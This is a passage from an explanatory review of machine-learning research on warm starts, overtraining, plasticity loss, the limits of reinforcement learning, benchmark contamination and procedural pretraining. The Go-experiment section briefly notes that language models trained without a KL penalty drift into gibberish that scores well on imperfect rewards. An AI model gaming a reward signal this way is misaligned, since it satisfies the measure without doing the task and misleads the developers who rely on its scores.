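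To test the theory, researchers trained a ResNet18 on random labels and then on the true ones. It reached zero training loss but only 48% accuracy on new photographs. They then continued training with 20% of the labels flipped at random, without weight decay or augmentation, and the network's accuracy came within one percentage point of what ordinary training achieves from a random start. From another poor solution, with 76% accuracy, it recovered completely. In both cases accuracy rose as the total curvature fell, but this correlation doesn't prove that flatness caused the improvement.

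### Training on part of the data first

Earlier training on correct labels, and not just on artificial random ones, can handicap a network. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a ResNet18 on half of the CIFAR10 training photographs until it had fitted them, then on the whole set. This is called a warm start, and companies that receive new data every day would like to use it to avoid retraining from scratch. With plain gradient descent, the warm-started network classified 51.7% of new photographs correctly, against 56.2% for a network trained on all the data from the beginning. With Adam, a more sophisticated training method, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%.

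Even a few passes over the first half of the data lowered accuracy somewhat. Logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has no separate valleys, lost almost none. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, a ResNet trained with Adam lost only 0.1 points. All these networks were trained without augmentation and at a low learning rate, so even the better figures are far below the 95% in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

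Weight penalties helped but did not close the gap. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size did, but those networks took about as long to train as new ones, and their final weights bore little relation to their starting weights. Like the image networks that recovered from random labels, they seem to have lost most of their earlier training in the process.

Ash and Adams found a cheaper remedy, which they call shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, they replace every weight *w* with

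λ*w* + noise, where 0 < λ < 1

In a simple network of three layers, halving every weight can divide the output scores by eight without changing their order. Suppose the correct answer scores 8 and the only other answer scores 0, which gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9997. After shrinking, the scores are 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.73. The network still gives the right answer, but the lower probability means that the old examples contribute to the gradient again. Ash and Adams found that in ordinary warm starts the gradients from new examples were much larger than those from old examples, and that shrinking made them more equal. Networks treated this way generalised about as well as newly initialised networks and trained faster.

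### When memorising random labels helps

Training on random labels can also help a network learn faster later. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained the image network VGG16 on 20,000 randomly labelled photographs and then on 25,000 different ones. In some settings it learned the second set faster than a new network did, whether the second set had true or random labels. The researchers had rescaled the weights to their original size before the second round of training, so a change in scale doesn't explain the speed-up.

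The first layer of such a network processes patches a few pixels wide. Maennel and colleagues show that training on random labels aligns its weights with the patterns in which these patches vary most, such as differences in brightness from one side to the other. The first layer learns much the same thing from true and random labels, because a small patch contains almost no information about whether the picture shows a frog or a truck.

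The harm arises in the later layers. They specialise in the particular labels they were trained on, and more of their units stop responding to any new input. These units receive no gradient while their output is zero, so they also stop learning. With a different starting scale and number of random classes, this effect outweighed the benefit, and the network learned the second set more slowly.

Even where training was faster, the network's final accuracy on new photographs was lower than without the random labels. Maennel and colleagues did not investigate this loss of accuracy.

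### What carries over to language models

Such a trap is less likely in language models than in these image networks, because most of what language models memorise is true and useful, so later training doesn't push the model to forget it. For example, a model that has memorised the capital of Australia will give the right answer however long it trains. Memorisation causes problems mainly when a model uses a stored answer in place of a procedure.

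Language models also seldom reach zero loss in pretraining, because they cannot store all of their training text and nobody can predict every next word of a new passage. The gradient therefore doesn't vanish as it did for the image networks. But fine-tuning often repeats a small set of examples, and Dai and colleagues saw learning stall during fine-tuning once models could recite their training answers.

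Most of the relevant research on language models addresses the broader question of whether long pretraining makes a model harder to adapt. It rarely measures how much the model has memorised, so it can only test the trapping claim indirectly.

### Longer pretraining, worse fine-tuning

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved during pretraining, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model had improved steadily up to its last version, at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, that version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it was no better than the version from 1.5 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining, and did not find it in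 models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

Their explanation is that longer training makes a model more fragile. They pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had seen, the more the noise harmed its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more harm to models that had seen more tokens. A lower rate reduced the damage but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

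They also analysed a simple linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But if noise with standard deviation γ then disturbs the weights, the new feature adds at least 2*d*γ²σ to the loss, where *d* is the number of inputs. Learning any feature weaker than 2*d*γ² therefore leaves the network worse off after the noise. With *d* = 100 and γ = 0.05, that threshold is 0.5. Longer training adds weaker features, so the network eventually learns some below the threshold if the task has any.

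Overtraining in this sense is nearly the opposite of being trapped, because fine-tuning changed these models too easily and they lost abilities they already had. There were also some signs that long pretraining made models worse at learning the new task. OLMo-1B's instruction-following score fell, and small models pretrained on the most tokens did worse on two of six fine-tuning tasks, even when the researchers chose the best learning rate for each model.

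### Learning rates and sharpness

Springer and colleagues' later saved versions of OLMo-1B had trained on more tokens, but also at lower learning rates, because developers usually lower the rate as pretraining proceeds. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate is what makes models fragile.

Their argument starts from the fact that the learning rate limits how sharply curved a valley gradient descent can settle in. If the loss is ½*sx*², where *s* is the curvature, each step with learning rate η multiplies *x* by 1 − η*s*. When *s* is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so *x* changes sign and grows with every step. A learning rate of 0.01 therefore rules out valleys with a curvature above 200, while a rate of 0.001 allows curvatures up to 2,000. Lowering the rate means a model can settle in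 a sharper valley, where a later change of the same size to its weights raises the loss more.

Large language models are trained with more complicated methods, so this threshold is only a guide. But in two open models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, then rose steeply when the rate fell near the end of pretraining. For SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues say that this evidence does not prove causation.

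Another possible explanation for the forgetting is that a model with limited capacity that has learned more in pretraining may have to give up more of that knowledge to learn something new. This can't fully explain the forgetting, because the learning rate used in fine-tuning also affected it. Among copies of the same model that fitted the fine-tuning data equally well, those fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their earlier abilities.

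Learning-rate decay does not fully account for overtraining either. In Springer and colleagues' experiments with small models, every model ended training at a learning rate of zero, but those trained on more tokens were still more fragile. Longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so the effect of decay is difficult to separate from that of additional tokens.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters under several learning rate schedules. The 8-billion-parameter model with a constant rate did worse than the best of the others before fine-tuning but scored 1.1 points higher after it. For the smaller model the gain was 0.3 points, or 0.7 after pretraining on 2 trillion tokens. Decaying the learning rate made the smaller model two to three times as sharp. The gains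 are modest but in the direction implied by Rofin and colleagues' account.

Another way to avoid sharp valleys is to penalise them directly. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained models with a method that moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights that can change slightly in any direction without raising the loss much. They fine-tuned models of 60 million parameters on code until all had learned it equally well. The loss on ordinary text rose by 0.1 in models pretrained this way and by 0.5 in the others.

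Slower learning alone does not explain this difference, because when Watts and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss, the ones trained by the new method still forgot less. A short period of training with the method can also undo part of the fragility in a model that has already been trained. When they applied it for 50 billion tokens to a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion, forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics fell by 31%.

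Weight decay also helps. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Models pretrained with more than the usual 0.1 performed better after fine-tuning. For a billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best performance on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Weight decay also reduced overfitting to the pretraining text, but the researchers did not test whether this was why the models adapted better.

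### Loss of plasticity

A model may also become slower to learn, whether or not it forgets. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for it in models of 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary table. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so every test began with a model that had never trained on Vietnamese.

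At first, practice with other languages helped most models to learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The smallest got worse from the second cycle, while one with 83 million parameters improved until the seventh. The point at which the decline began followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P the number of parameters. A model ten times larger can therefore train on about 6.7 times as many tokens before it starts to decline. For a billion parameters the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion it gives about 9 trillion. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion, so by this estimate it would be well past that point.

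The estimate extends a line fitted to much smaller models, and the effect is small. Even the improvement before the decline was only about 1.5% in the largest model, and the researchers had to smooth their measurements to find the turning points. Three of the smaller models were trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages and also declined, so switching abruptly between languages isn't the only cause.

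Learning-rate decay can't explain these results, because each block of training used a constant rate after a short warm-up. None of the internal changes that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured explained them consistently either. Weights tended to grow during training, but in one model they shrank for twelve cycles while learning got worse. In another, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but the model with the most severe decline showed no increase in inactive units after its fifth cycle. The researchers suggest possible remedies, including stronger weight decay, resetting inactive units, and Ash and Adams's method of shrinking the weights and adding noise, but they did not test them.

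## Whether pretrained knowledge limits what reinforcement learning can find

A model's habits from earlier training affect which methods it tries during reinforcement learning. On this basis, Han and colleagues hypothesise that next-token pretraining leaves models in a "local minimum" of reasoning that is hard to escape. If they are right, a model is trapped mainly because it rarely tries better methods.

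The idea comes from the game of Go. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned only by playing against itself and became stronger. But AlphaZero also differed in other ways, including its network design, so the comparison doesn't show that imitation held AlphaGo back. Han and colleagues ran three sets of experiments.

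### Obscure programming languages

The first experiment tested whether models can apply familiar algorithms in unfamiliar languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Befunge programs are laid out on a grid and can run across it in any direction. The tasks, such as printing two letters or sorting five items, are easy in Python, and the prompt explained the language and gave examples. Six models averaged about 12% accuracy in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. GPT-4o printed the right two letters in Brainfuck at most 13% of the time and never sorted a list.

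OpenAI's o1 did much better in Brainfuck. It printed the letters correctly in about two thirds of cases and copied a five-character string in 95%, but sorted only 1% of lists. Han and colleagues attribute its lead to extensive reinforcement learning. That explanation fits poorly with their hypothesis, because o1 also began with ordinary pretraining.

Newer models at first seemed to do no better. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) set 80 programming problems in five obscure languages. The code-hosting site GitHub lists 684,596 projects tagged Python, but only 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare, two of the obscure languages. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the obscure languages, even with several rounds of feedback. Three worked examples in the prompt added only 0.8 percentage points on average.

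Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to models working as agents, which could edit files and run their programs as often as they liked before submitting. The results for GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck show how much the conditions matter:

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved, of 80 |
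|---|---|
| Write one program after reading the documentation | 2 |
| Revise it up to five times after seeing the output | 5 |
| Work as an agent, but write only Brainfuck | 29 |
| Work as an agent and use other languages | 79 |

GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages. In Brainfuck, it usually wrote a Python program that generated the code. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same. On one problem, it first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed, and then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes, which passed. Python lets a programmer name a memory cell and reuse code, whereas in Brainfuck one small edit can put every later command on the wrong cell.

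The low scores therefore came largely from having to write long, fragile programs without running them enough. The best agents could transfer what they knew about algorithms because they knew Python. They depended on that knowledge, and solved only about a third of the Brainfuck problems when they couldn't use another language. Weaker models needed more than an explanation of the method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 problems when given a written description, but solved 64 when given a library of Python helper code.

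None of these tests compares models with different kinds of pretraining. They show that performance can collapse in an unfamiliar language, but not that next-token prediction is the cause.

### Go with and without imitation

The Go experiment comes closer, because it varies how training begins. On a 9×9 board, Han and colleagues trained one agent entirely by reinforcement learning. Another first learned to imitate games by the top 100 players and then continued with reinforcement learning, during which it maximised

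expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the agent's current policy, π₀ is the policy it learned by imitation, and KL measures how much their choices differ. A larger β keeps the agent closer to human play. Developers often use the same penalty on language models to stop them from drifting into unnatural text.

The agent trained from scratch won every game against one that had only learned by imitation. It won 66% of games against the agent that continued training with a β of 0.1, and 92% against the one with a β of 0.5.

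The widening gap points to the penalty as the cause, although Han and colleagues conclude that supervised pretraining restricts exploration. The penalty applies throughout training and changes which policy scores best, so an agent that stays close to human play when β is large may be doing exactly what its objective rewards. Han and colleagues accept that both agents could reach the same optimal play without the penalty and with unlimited training. But they argue that language models need the penalty, because without it they start producing gibberish that scores well. This problem comes from imperfect rewards, and a checker of final answers is harder to fool in this way.

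Go is also unusually suited to learning from scratch. Somebody wins even when both players are beginners, so every game provides a signal. A program that strings random words together will almost never solve a mathematics problem, so it would get almost no signal. Han and colleagues themselves consider reinforcement learning from scratch infeasible with a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens, and suggest starting with simpler artificial tasks.

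### Fine-tuning that removes the working

In their third experiment, Han and colleagues trained a Qwen language model with 1.5 billion parameters to pick the orthogonal vector from four options, using 100 problems for training and 100 for testing. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, if the products of their matching entries add up to zero. For example, [−2, −1, 0] and [0, 0, 2] are orthogonal, because 0 + 0 + 0 = 0.

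| Training | Training problems correct | Test problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 88% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 94% | 93% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 80% |

The supervised examples contained only questions and answers. After 100 passes over them, the model answered immediately instead of writing out its working, so reinforcement learning had no working to reward. Test accuracy was 82% after fine-tuning alone, and reinforcement learning did not improve it.

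With 100 test questions, the gain from 89% to 93% could easily be chance, but the gap between 93% and 80% is less likely to be. The experiment shows that one stage of training can suppress a procedure that the next stage needs, but the stage that did so was fine-tuning. Both versions of the model had gone through the same next-token pretraining, which enabled the original model to reason through the problems. Han and colleagues chose the task partly because the model could already produce some correct reasoning that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

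The training settings also made recovery unlikely. Reinforcement learning lasted only 31 updates, with a β of 0.5, the stricter of the two values in the Go experiment. The fine-tuned model already answered all the training problems correctly. If reinforcement learning used those same problems, nearly every attempt received the same reward, which provided almost no signal for changing the model.

Han and colleagues relate their result to the finding by Chu and colleagues (2025) that supervised fine-tuning leads models to memorise, while reinforcement learning leads them to generalise. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) lends this some support, reporting that rewarding only the final output helped models follow new combinations of familiar instructions, such as "jump twice and turn left". But the contrast does not always hold, since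 Xie and colleagues' models became better at new logic puzzles after supervised fine-tuning on answers alone.

### How often a model has to try a procedure

A simple calculation shows why starting habits matter. Suppose a model either recalls an answer or carries out a procedure, and chooses the procedure with probability *p*. The procedure succeeds with probability *q* and recall with probability *r*, so the expected reward is

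J = *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*

Training adjusts the model's preference, which we can write as θ = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A small change in θ changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. The slope that the training follows, called the policy gradient, is therefore

dJ/dθ = (*q* − *r*) · *p*(1 − *p*)

If the procedure always works and recall never does, *q* − *r* is 1. The gradient is then 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when *p* is 0.001, which is 250 times weaker. In practice the signal is also rare, because at the lower *p* a batch of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁶) of containing the procedure at least once.

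What happens in the other 98.4% of batches depends on the training method. A common one, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and gives every attempt an "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. Dividing by the standard deviation helps when successes are rare. One success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of about 3.9, which reduces the difference in average signal from a factor of 250 to about 125.

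Memorised answers affect the gradient through the factor *q* − *r*. If recall already gets 90% of the training problems right, the gradient is ten times weaker than if it gets none right. If recall gets all of them right, the reward does not favour the procedure. And if the model makes so many mistakes in the procedure that recall succeeds more often, training makes the procedure even rarer. Developers can avoid this by choosing problems whose answers the model has not memorised, though *p* may still be tiny.

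A weak gradient causes a plateau rather than a permanent trap, because the gradient grows as *p* grows and progress speeds up. If training followed the exact gradient with small steps of a fixed size, raising *p* from 0.001 to 0.5 would take about 76 times as long as raising it from 0.1 to 0.5. The plateau becomes a trap in practice when the procedure is so rare that it never occurs within the training budget.

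### An experiment with a known starting habit

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this with small models whose pretraining they controlled completely. The models learned from 9 million text games in which a player has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in some games the lock has changed and only another tool, a hammer, will open the chest. After *k* failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

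ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2ᵏ)

where ν is the share of games with a changed lock. If ν is 5%, the probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is the better choice once it passes about 44%, so a good player tries the key twice.

Reinforcement learning worked well when the pretraining games often showed players switching at the right time. For a lock that changes in 5% of games, the models initially chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. After reinforcement learning, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. The models used the key less when it was the wrong choice, even though most of their rewards had come from using the key.

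The researchers then made timely switching rarer in the pretraining games. Most runs still learned it when it occurred in one of every 23 decisions after two failures. None of the 90 runs learned it at rates of one in 232 or lower, and in those runs reinforcement learning cut the already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

A group of attempts counted as successful if at least one attempt switched to the hammer and won, and the expected number of successful groups predicted whether a run would learn to switch. A run with about 35 expected successful groups had an even chance of learning to switch, a run with 10 had a one-in-ten chance, and a run with 80 had a nine-in-ten chance. In the earlier example, where *p* is 0.001 and each group has 16 attempts, getting 35 successful groups would take about 2,200 groups, or 35,000 attempts. If *p* were 0.00001, it would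 take about 3.5 million attempts. The threshold depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model, so these totals are only illustrations.

The failures at a switch rate of one in 232 therefore reflected a limited training budget. When the team gave 20 runs four or eight times as much training, 15 learned to switch, compared with the 15.1 that the count predicted. A switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of being learned.

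Successful runs usually learned to switch tools for all nine kinds of obstacle in the test. In one case, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points for an obstacle where the model had never tried the other tool during reinforcement learning. The model had evidently learned a general procedure of switching tools after repeated failures from its successes on other obstacles.

This is the best evidence here that pretraining can limit what reinforcement learning finds, because the researchers varied the pretraining. It supports a weaker claim than Han and colleagues' hypothesis, since more training overcame the limit. The models were also tiny, with at most 85 million parameters. The researchers varied how often the right action appeared in the pretraining data, not how much the models had memorised.

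### When random rewards improve accuracy

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen recall. Shao and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially on mathematics tests even when the rewards were random, depended only on the format of the answer, or favoured wrong answers. A random reward is equally likely whatever the model does, so *q* and *r* are equal and the expected gradient in the calculation above is zero. Because the random reward contained no information about which answers were right, the improvement must have come from something the model could already do.

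Wu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that edited Chinese riddles, proposed contamination as the explanation, arguing that Qwen2.5 had probably memorised the tests during pretraining. Researchers check for this by showing a model the first part of a test question and seeing whether it can complete the question and give the answer.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated this check and then looked for the cause inside the network. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B showed signs of having memorised test questions, while Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B did not. As training with wrong rewards continued, Qwen2.5-Math assigned higher probability to the correct answers on MATH-500, a widely used test, but became worse at predicting the full text of the questions and answers. The Llama and OLMo models became worse at predicting both.

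The researchers also copied activations from the trained Qwen model into the original one, layer by layer, to see which layers restored the correct answers. Copying the feed-forward activations restored much of the accuracy in layers up to the 20th, but the effect dropped sharply from the 21st onwards. Yan and colleagues infer that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could raise or lower the model's performance on the contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening particular units in these layers. Copying activations had little effect in Llama.

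The comparison between models supports the contamination explanation. The internal evidence is less direct, because Yan and colleagues treated any question that changed from wrong to right as memorised, and a model may also start getting a question right because it lays out its solution better. They suggest this themselves for LiveMathBench, a test they believe Qwen had not seen. Accuracy on it rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random.

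A model can score higher after reinforcement learning because it recalls more, so gains by Qwen models on older tests are weak evidence of better reasoning. This doesn't show that recall blocks learning when the rewards are accurate and the problems are new.

### Whether the original model could already do it

Even without contamination, higher accuracy may not mean a new ability. Researchers usually test this by allowing many attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, called pass@k, is

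1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the chance per attempt from 1% to 50%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already find the solution before that training.

Yue and colleagues (2025) compared how many problems models could solve before and after reinforcement learning, given different numbers of attempts. Yang (2026) reports in *What Outcome RL Buys* that the trained models did better on a single attempt, but the originals did better when given hundreds. On MATH-500 and the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), only 0% to 1% of problems were solved by the trained model but not the original, with up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning adds no reasoning that the original model could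 not already produce.

Allowing a large number of attempts can overstate the original model's ability, however. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A language model also gives some probability to every possible text, so every solution is already there in a trivial sense. It is more useful to ask whether the model would produce the solution in a realistic number of attempts.

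Yang compared 20 published models with the reasoning models they came from, using eight attempts per problem instead of a very large number. Yang split each gain into three parts: finishing an answer before reaching the length limit, being right more often among finished answers, and solving problems on which the original finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. The third part, after subtracting the reverse cases, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, about five (3.5%) still counted as such after Yang took more samples or examined the solutions. The original models had already learned from stronger reasoning models, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

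Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that the changes from reinforcement learning were also concentrated in a small share of tokens. Training raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the solutions, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain.

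The improvement still matters, because each borrowed token changes everything that follows, and the resulting solutions were nearly twice as long as the original model's. Solving a problem may depend largely on choosing the right step at a few critical points. But the result suggests that the original model could carry out most of the steps once something steered it towards them.

### Solutions that disappear

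If the original model eventually overtakes the trained one, the trained model must have stopped finding some solutions, which researchers call loss of coverage. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) traced this loss to points in the training examples where a solution takes one of several plausible routes with no reason given for the choice. They mainly studied supervised fine-tuning, which can also reduce coverage.

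In one of their tasks, a model has to follow a chain of definitions, such as *n* = 10, *m* = *n* + 12 and *k* = *m* + 3, to find the value of a given variable. Several chains start from the same variable, and only one leads to the target. Solutions that work forwards must pick a chain at the start, and the training examples showed only the correct choice. As models trained on these solutions, their success rate with a single attempt rose steadily, but their success rate with many attempts rose and then fell. They had come to give a high probability to their chosen chain even when it was wrong. When the solutions worked backwards from the target, which leaves nothing to choose, the success rate with many attempts stayed close to perfect. Adding a short reason for each choice to the forward solutions also prevented the decline. Nguyen and colleagues found the same difference between forward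 and backward solutions with reinforcement learning.

The models could often still produce the missing solutions. On GSM8K, the researchers made models start from one of eight likely opening tokens instead of their usual one, and this restored part of the lost coverage without further training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the mixture of two models solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Training had made some solutions unlikely without removing the ability to produce them. Similarly, Ruan and colleagues' over-memorised model still solved problems but favoured fewer kinds of solution.

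### Evidence of new abilities

The strongest recent evidence that reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model with 27 billion parameters to write formal specifications for computer programs. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 85.7% of about 300 test problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after it. It solved 33 problems only after training and one only before. The trained model also solved more problems with eight attempts than the original did with 256. The original was still improving slightly with more attempts, so it might eventually solve some of the 33, but it would need too many attempts for this to be of much practical use.

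Other methods directly address the lack of initial success. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used programming tasks that the original model never solved in sampled attempts. Training first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. The model still passed all the tests less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, then its success rate rose to nearly 100%. The curve looks like grokking, but the delay occurred because the model had too few successes to reinforce, whereas a grokking network has already fitted its training examples.

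In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems that a model could solve only after many attempts or not at all, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The models could now solve 226 of the 538 problems they had originally failed, but could no longer solve 38 that they had solved before.

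The added solutions probably account for part of this gain, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning can find on its own. Contamination is unlikely to explain all of it. Yan and colleagues' check found no sign that Llama 3.1 8B had memorised the tests, and the instruction-tuned version of that model went from 73.6% to 88.0% on MATH-500. If a deep minimum had trapped these models, a few dozen examples would not have freed them.

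### Combining skills a model already has

The two sides agree more about tasks that combine simpler skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who taught models individual functions such as *f* and *g* but withheld the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn to combine functions, including in new settings. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning can use smaller tasks the original model could already solve to build solutions it lacked.

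*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite for a model fine-tuned only on single-step programs. Four versions of reinforcement learning all failed to teach it two-step programs. Before reinforcement learning, the model had produced no correct program in 512 attempts at each of 500 two-step tasks. Adding suitable supervised examples did improve its ability to combine steps, which is the reverse of what would be expected if fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises.

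The exploration problem can explain much of this disagreement. Reinforcement learning can build on a model's occasional success in combining two functions. The model in the last experiment had no success in 256,000 attempts, so training had almost nothing to reinforce, however well the model had learned the individual steps. This explanation still needs a direct test, because the studies use different tasks and models. Researchers could vary how often the right combination occurs before training, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did with the hammer.

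Reinforcement learning seems to help least when a task requires an operation that the model lacks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models on basic skills for organising data, but this helped little on a harder task that also required dividing points in a plane along a chosen dimension. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) checked for 60 basic skills in models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and found that reinforcement learning mainly changed how the models selected and combined skills they already had after fine-tuning. On this evidence, missing procedures and rare successes limit reinforcement learning more clearly than memorised facts do.

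## Teaching procedures first and storing facts separately

If memorising facts early leaves a model stuck with poor methods, as the local-minimum hypothesis suggests, then a model should reason better if it learns procedures before facts, or if its facts are stored outside the main network. Researchers have tried both approaches, though usually for other reasons as well, such as reducing the compute needed for training or making answers more accurate.

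### Text with rules but no facts

Procedural data are sequences generated by a simple program. They follow rules that a model can learn but contain no information about the world. One kind imitates a stack, which is a pile where only the top item can be removed:

push A, push B, pop, push C

"Push" puts a symbol on the pile and "pop" removes the top one. Here "pop" removes B, and the pile ends with C on top of A. The model reads the operations and must list what is left. There are far too many long random sequences to memorise, so it has to keep track of the pile. Other procedural data includes balanced brackets, such as ([()][]), lists to copy or sort, and cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which a fixed rule updates every cell from the states of its neighbours.

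Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, first tried such data on very small transformers. In one test, a network saw 30 markers, each paired with a value, and had to give the value for one of them. Practice with brackets beforehand raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within each practice sequence, which destroyed the rule. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer also lowered accuracy sharply, so the benefit did not come only from the sizes of the weights.

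Practising one procedure could also make another harder to learn. Networks that had practised removing duplicates from a list later got 45% of the digits right in a form of addition, compared with 76% for networks with no practice. On the marker test, the same practice raised accuracy only from 11% to 19%, but accuracy rose to 89% when Jiang and colleagues kept the practised attention layers and reset the rest of the network. Earlier training can evidently hinder later learning even when it contains no facts to memorise.

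They then trained larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on ordinary data. In their main comparisons, starting with about 2 million tokens of procedural data, between 0.1% and 0.3% of the total, improved the models' predictions of web text, code and mathematics. Models given procedural data first needed only 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to match the loss that ordinary models reached with all the data. Because the ordinary models did reach that loss, this is evidence of faster learning, not of escape from a trap.

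### Grids that follow hidden rules

Han and Agrawal, two of the researchers who proposed the local-minimum hypothesis, also worked on *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026). The study used grids of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. The update rule was a small neural network with random weights, which computed each cell's next state from the cell and its eight neighbours. Every sequence had a new rule, so a language model could predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. To remove overly repetitive sequences, the researchers discarded any that a standard compression program could shrink to less than half their size.

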